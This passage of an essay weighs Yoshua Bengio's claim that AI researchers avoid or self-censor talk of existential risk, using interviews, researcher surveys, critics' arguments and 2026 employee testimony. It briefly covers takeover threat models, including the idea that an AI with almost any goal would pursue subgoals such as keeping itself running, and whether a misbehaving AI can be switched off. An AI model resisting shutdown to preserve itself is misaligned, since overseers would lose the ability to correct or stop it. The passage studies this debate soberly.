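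Only one of his claims is directly about silence. The introduction to *'AI Godfather' Yoshua Bengio*, an October 2023 interview in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists "taboos among AI researchers" as one of the topics, along with why top researchers may disagree about the risks. The phrase is the magazine's, and it doesn't specify what the taboos forbid, who enforces them or what happens to anyone who breaks one. What they forbid matters because a taboo on predicting extinction would silence different people from a taboo on criticising a colleague's research.

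Another of his remarks suggests that such a taboo might work through ridicule. In July 2024 Bengio wrote that extreme risks were "not being systematically ridiculed anymore", which implies that they once were. Ridicule can be enough to keep people off a subject, even if nobody loses a grant over it. Besides making researchers censor themselves, it may keep them from ever reading about an idea, so that they have no private worry to conceal. A taboo could therefore cause much of the unfamiliarity that Bengio complains about.

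People who wanted other issues to get attention also pressed Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe. This pressure was unusual in that they were arguing with him about priorities, and he carried on. He was already established, and he told Wiblin that changing direction is easier for people in that position, which suggests that a younger researcher might find the same request harder to refuse.

Bengio does not describe a colleague in any of these posts and interviews who admits to being afraid in private and says otherwise in public, or name anyone who lost funding, a job or professional standing for warning about AI. He may be protecting confidences, since a colleague who is afraid to speak would probably not want him to tell the story. But without such examples, his account of the taboo is one insider's impression, and there is very little to check it against.

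### Fermi's ten per cent

Bengio's August post also offers an explanation of the disagreement that doesn't depend on bias or fear. He credits it to Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, who observed that caution means different things in scientific inquiry and in decision-making. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi were considering whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and Fermi put the chance at about 10%. Szilard later wrote that Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down this possibility, while Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take all the necessary precautions.

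The two men could have agreed that the chance was exactly 10%. That is too low for a scientist to announce the result as true, but too high for an official to ignore when the result could be an atomic bomb. In the same way, a researcher who thinks an AI catastrophe is 10% likely might tell a journalist that there is no good evidence for one, and mean this as ordinary scientific care. Bengio could hold the same estimate and call for regulation. Strictly speaking, the researcher is self-censoring, but because of a standard of proof that no colleague has to enforce.

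Bengio wants people both to avoid claims they cannot support as scientists and to take precautions under uncertainty as decision-makers. This is hard to do when talking to a reporter, because the public will not always notice which role the speaker is in.

The example also favors Szilard in hindsight, because the chain reaction worked. Fermi himself led the team that achieved it in 1942. Few people retell 10% dangers that came to nothing, although there should be about nine for every one that came true. The example also leaves open what counts as a precaution. Szilard tried to persuade physicists to keep their findings secret, but he also drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to speed up American work on chain reactions in case Germany got there first. An AI company that races ahead because someone less careful might win could cite his example.

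Bengio uses an idea from machine learning to explain disagreement with researchers who put the chance of catastrophe near zero, which the example of Szilard and Fermi doesn't cover. A common way to train a model, called maximum likelihood, is to look for the model that makes the observed data most probable. Two models trained this way can make the same predictions on their training data and conflicting predictions on unfamiliar data. AI researchers all have the same history of AI to learn from, and it doesn't include superhuman AI, so they can interpret that history equally well and still make opposite predictions about superhuman AI.

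His remedy is to combine, as a Bayesian would, every view that is consistent with facts and logic. Suppose one researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and another at 0.1%. Weighting them equally gives about 10%, which is half the first researcher's estimate but a hundred times the second's. Combining views therefore tends to favour precaution. But someone who gives the first view a weight of only 1% gets about 0.3%, so researchers can still disagree about the risk if they disagree about the weights.

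### Arguing from motives

If Bengio is right that many of his colleagues look away from the risk because it is painful to think about, that is a reason to put less trust in researchers who say things will be fine, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous. A homeowner who dreads moving has a motive to dismiss a flood warning. Their reassurance counts for less because they would have called the house safe either way, but the warning may still be wrong. Whether AI is dangerous has to be judged from the arguments.

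The same reason for doubt applies to people who warn about the risk. Bengio accepted this in August 2023, when he wrote that cognitive biases were most likely still affecting his own thinking. He asked people with strong positions on both sides, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty. He has more at stake now, because he has since built a nonprofit and a research programme around the danger. If people who said that AI would be fine find it hard to back down, he presumably would too. He told 80,000 Hours that he was "totally at ease" with the possibility of being wrong, and that he hoped he was.

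Wiblin told Bengio that he too was tempted to explain his opponents' views by their wish to feel good about their work. But he said that opponents explain the views of people like him in a similar way, by saying that they have read too much science fiction or want to believe that their safety work is important, and he finds this frustrating and not at all persuasive. Bengio agreed and said that the only honest course is to go through each argument against precaution in turn, even though this is "not very effective".

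His July 2024 post takes up 13 positions one after another and leaves the psychological factors for a later post. Several of the positions do not deny the risk, though talk of avoidance tends to hide this. People who think that treaties will fail, that it is too late to regulate, or that China would win if the West slowed down may be as worried as Bengio and disagree with him only about what to do.

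He has not always kept to this method. In August 2023 he asked for humility and a more compassionate view of opponents. That autumn, when Lovely mentioned critics who call existential risk speculative, Bengio said "I think it's dishonest", and he said much the same of the argument that discussing the risk distracts from present harms. Dishonesty is a far more serious charge than avoidance, because it implies that the critics don't believe what they say. Bengio gave no evidence of that, and some of them may only have been playing down a possibility they could not prove, as Fermi did.

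## What surveys, signatures and colleagues' own words show

Yann LeCun is the colleague whose view is hardest for Bengio to explain, because LeCun knows the arguments and still thinks the fear is misplaced. Any theory about why researchers are not worried should fit the reasons they give, so LeCun's reasons are a good place to start.

### Colleagues who disagree in public

LeCun gave his reasons to The Hub, a Canadian news site, before a public debate against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on 22 June 2023. He called AI safety "just another engineering problem". He compared asking for safe human-level AI in 2023 to asking for safe turbojets in 1930, because in each case nobody had yet invented the technology.

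He argues, roughly, that superhuman AI will not appear by surprise, because engineers will have to build it deliberately. They will begin with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a closed environment where they can switch them off, and make them smarter step by step. These systems, he says, will have no wish to dominate anyone, since that wish comes from evolution in social species, and even orangutans lack it. Criminals will get AI too, but the people defending against them are more numerous and better funded, and will have better AI. If nobody can make the technology safe, people will not build it, just as they gave up on the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s.

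LeCun agreed with the pessimists on one point, calling language models such as ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" and expecting them to stay unsafe however large they became. This did not worry him, because he believed they lacked essential components and bet that more controllable designs would replace them within five years. The bet runs until mid-2028, but as of December 2026 companies are still building on language models and turning them into agents.

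The promise to stop looks like the weakest step. Engineers made jet engines safe partly by studying crashes, and no crash could kill everyone. LeCun's gradual approach would keep failures small only if competing companies proceed gradually and give up when they should. Bengio's argument about harmful subgoals also does not depend on AI having a desire to dominate.

LeCun may well be wrong, but it is hard to call this avoidance. He said he had thought a lot about how to design AI for safety, and he gave a date by which anyone could check his prediction. In his last answer, he came closest to what Bengio describes. He said he was not worried because he had a potential solution, although nobody had built it. That does sound like a conveniently reassuring argument. But Bengio has also become more hopeful because of a design he has not finished, so anyone who holds this against LeCun should hold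 it against Bengio too.

There is a small sign that LeCun had not followed his opponent closely. He described Bengio as more concerned with immediate threats than with a superintelligent system taking over, a month after Bengio had published his argument about rogue AI. (Bengio did put deliberate misuse first in that argument, so the description was not baseless.)

Sasha Luccioni and Timnit Gebru disagree with Bengio mainly about which harms deserve attention. Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told the BBC in May 2023 that society should focus on biased systems, predictive policing and chatbots that spread misinformation. She called these "very concrete harms" and the destruction of humanity a "hypothetical risk". Gebru, a computer scientist who used to work on AI ethics at Google, dismissed the concerns in the pause letter as "fearmongering and AI hype", as Patriquin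 reported.

The best case for their view begins with the evidence for present harms. When the police stop someone because of a faulty prediction, both the victim and the system are known, and a regulator can measure the error and order a fix. Nobody can do that for a machine that does not exist. Politicians also have limited time, and the hours they spend on extinction are not spent helping that victim. Gebru's use of the word "hype" suggests a further objection, that warning about a product powerful enough to end humanity also advertises it. Bengio replies that the same rules would help with both kinds of harm. He may be right, but that dispute is about policy, not anyone's emotional comfort.

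Self-image explains these two critics badly. They say that AI is hurting people now, which is not a comforting belief for an AI researcher. Gebru had also paid a price for criticism of this kind. Her job at Google ended in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. (She says the company fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.)

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, made a similar argument in April 2023, when he worried that ideas from science fiction would drown out the real concerns. Gomez sells AI, so there is more reason to suspect that the argument suits him, but that doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

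### What researchers answer anonymously

Surveys reach researchers who never give interviews. The best-known one, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. The team wrote to about 20,000 people and 15% took part, according to the *FAQ* that Katja Grace published in October 2025 for AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey.

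The team asked what probability people put on AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". To see whether the wording mattered, they gave each person one of three versions at random. The 2024 preprint has the results:

| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
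| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row covers only extinction caused by losing control of AI, which cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the median answer to that version was twice as high, perhaps because a named cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. This inconsistency shows that the estimates are rough. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

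If the respondents were representative, these answers show that the field is not simply in denial. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the survey leaned towards alarm. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) objected in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that an organisation focused on existential risk had asked researchers to forecast it, as if they had special knowledge of the answer, and had left no room for other ways of framing the risks.

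AI Impacts has a good reply to the objection that worried people were more likely to take the survey. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of the subject.

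That result is also a problem for Bengio. If researchers have to read about the risk before they can take it seriously, those who had hardly thought about it should have given lower numbers. People may write 5% when they mean "small but not zero", in which case the median could hide real differences between the groups.

The same question allows a rough check of Bengio's guess that autumn that perhaps 5% of the field now paid attention to existential risk. Just over 10% of respondents said they had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a great deal of thought. That subject is broader than extinction, and people interested in it were probably more likely to take part, so the result is fairly consistent with his guess.

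O'Donovan and colleagues ran a larger survey in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, or about 4%. The 7.6% response rate they report counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into categories. Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. Another 4.0% were about alignment and control, 2.0% about advanced AI and 1.0% about human disempowerment. The four categories closest to Bengio's fear add up to about one in ten answers, or fewer if some answers were counted in more than one category.

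In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, answered that the "survey suggests not". But the question allowed only one worry. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance can sensibly worry more about misinformation, which is already here, so the 3% and the 5% do not contradict each other. The 2024 answers do show that Luccioni's priorities are much closer than Bengio's to the ordinary researcher's. They also show that researchers were generally cheerful about AI, with 87% thinking that its benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

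More recent surveys have asked narrower groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030, even with practical efforts to prevent one. "Catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, an amount a single hurricane can cause. The experts qualified through work on AI research, governance or safety, so they do not represent the field as a whole.

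Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience almost the same extinction question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. In November of that year, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could favour that policy because of concerns about jobs or concentrated power rather than extinction.

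People still rely on the 2023 survey for the broad field's estimate of the probability of extinction. In October 2025, AI Impacts described the results of its 2024 survey as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still compared 241 language models with the researchers surveyed in 2023.

### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Bengio's claim about unfamiliarity is easier to test than his claims about emotion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest to testing it. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI risk.

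Many did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. For 63%, "instrumental convergence" was a term they had never heard or had only heard of. It is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to pursue certain subgoals, such as keeping itself running, which is close to the centre of Bengio's argument. (Field's abstract states that only 21% had heard of the term, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

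Respondents who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

This weakly supports Bengio. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Roughly ten of the 111 were safety researchers, who learn the vocabulary on the job and presumably chose the work because they were worried. They alone could explain much of the correlation.

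Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell and, as a baseline, a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. Since the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached this stage, this is weak evidence against Bengio, who says he persuades people over hours of conversation.

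In Field's study, about 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Unless different people answered the two questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but a journalist could quote a person who holds both in support of either side.

### What it would take to detect self-censorship

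Even a perfect anonymous survey could not show that researchers hide their fears. Suppose 40% of them privately put the risk at 10% or more, and only 5% say so in public. Those who stay silent may fear ridicule, but they may also think a 10% guess is not worth announcing, or nobody may have asked them. To tell these reasons apart, a study would need to record what the same people say under their own names.

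People have still tried to argue from the gap between what researchers say in surveys and what they say in public. The Effective Altruism Forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* called the public tone of machine-learning researchers "wildly out of step" with their survey answers. A commenter questioned whether the reported probabilities were considered beliefs, and the example of Fermi suggests that this objection has some force. In another forum discussion, *existential risk from ai survey results*, a commenter noted that if people play down their views in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than public statements do, but did not find that pattern in the available figures. Those figures came from different groups of people, so they could not settle the question either.

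Bengio's taboo might create what social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) defines this as a situation in which a majority privately disagree with a norm but publicly follow it because they misjudge what everyone else thinks. Economists found a clear case in Saudi Arabia in 2020, which *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) summarises. Most of the young married men they surveyed privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Telling some of them the true figure made those men more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

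The organisers of a similar study could recruit 1,000 AI researchers and ask each for a probability of catastrophe. They would promise a random half anonymity and tell the other half that their answers will be published with their names. Suppose 40% of the anonymous group give a probability of at least 10%, but only 25% of the named group do. The expectation of being named has then probably lowered the answers, because with 500 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about six percentage points. The organisers would also have to count refusals, since the most frightened researchers might decline to answer under their names.

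They could then ask everyone to guess what their colleagues had answered. If most people guessed too low, that would suggest pluralistic ignorance. With permission, an independent party could also compare each person's private answer with their papers, posts and interviews, and ask those who had kept quiet why. None of this would detect avoidance, because people who have never let themselves think about the risk have no private estimate to report.

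Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI researchers, and none of the surveys above compared people's private answers with their public statements. Others also suspect self-censorship. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, found six speakers who blamed delays in safety work on complacency and denial, including self-censorship by researchers who find the risks unsettling. It also found one who attributed the fear of extinction to male status anxiety. These counts don't show how many of the accusations are true.

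### Academics in public

Without a direct study, the remaining evidence is what people do publicly. Descriptions of the extinction statement, such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), usually say only that "hundreds" signed it, without separating professors from executives. That is still enough to estimate an upper limit on the share of academics who signed. AI Impacts found about 20,000 recent authors at six venues. If 1,000 people had signed and all of them were in that group, they would make up 5% of it. The real share must be smaller, because the heads of several AI companies also signed.

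That is far below the 38% to 51% who anonymously gave a chance of 10% or more a few months later. Fear is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Many researchers probably never received an invitation to sign, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still not consider it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that academics had reasons to keep quiet. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of objections written before Bengio changed his mind, includes one called "Keep it Quiet". People who held this view feared that talk of AI risk would endanger research funding, invite regulation and damage the field's reputation, perhaps bringing on another "AI winter", a period when money and interest dry up. This is more specific than anything Bengio has said about the taboo. It shows that somebody made the argument, but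 not how many researchers kept quiet because of it.

By December 2025 people were talking openly about the dangers of future AI, at least at NeurIPS in San Diego. Landymore, in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, summarised a report by Alex Reisner of The Atlantic, who heard many people there discuss those dangers in grand terms. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci complained in a keynote that researchers were having the wrong nightmares. When someone in the audience objected that everybody already knew about harms such as chatbot addiction, she answered, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction."

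Reisner's impression was nearly the opposite of Bengio's. He thought many developers were working on tangible problems while imagined ones dominated the public conversation, including among the most prominent developers. If he was right, the pressure at that conference was to talk about catastrophe. But both Reisner and Tufekci wanted present harms to get more attention, and a few days at one event cannot show what younger researchers felt able to say in their own departments.

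### Company employees

People at AI companies have other reasons to stay silent, such as confidentiality rules, company stock and the risk of being fired. They do not seem to have been much more worried than academics. Karanam reports that in 2024, about the same proportion of people in industry and in universities named existential risk as their main worry.

In July 2026 Axios wrote that the people building AI said alarming things in private and said them publicly "in more careful ways". That September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years before resigning from Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

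This is the most direct testimony of self-censorship from anyone other than Bengio, and other employees supported it under their own names. Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or higher, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

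Zeteo suggested that these people had been keeping their fears to themselves. For some of them that seems unfair. Hubinger's job is to work on this danger, and Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that thinking about how to stop it had been his day job. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, credits Paul Christiano, who also spoke up that week, with an influential safety paper from 2016. The executives had not hidden the basic belief either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%. Coxon accuses them of softening their tone, which is a milder form of self-censorship than denying a fear outright.

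Company staff had also acted together before Coxon resigned. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, dated 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A general taboo on worry seems unlikely in workplaces where that many people will sign such a letter. But signing alongside a thousand others is much safer than speaking alone, and the letter was about the pace of development, so it does not show how likely each signatory thinks a catastrophe is.

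OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how much harder individual cases are to interpret. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company announced on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation that it said had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

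Outsiders cannot tell from these statements what information METR received or whether the rules allowed sharing it. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because employees who are unsure what the rules allow may say less than they are permitted to. A university researcher who wants to warn about extinction does not have to worry about such rules, so the case is poor evidence for the academic taboo that Bengio described in 2023.
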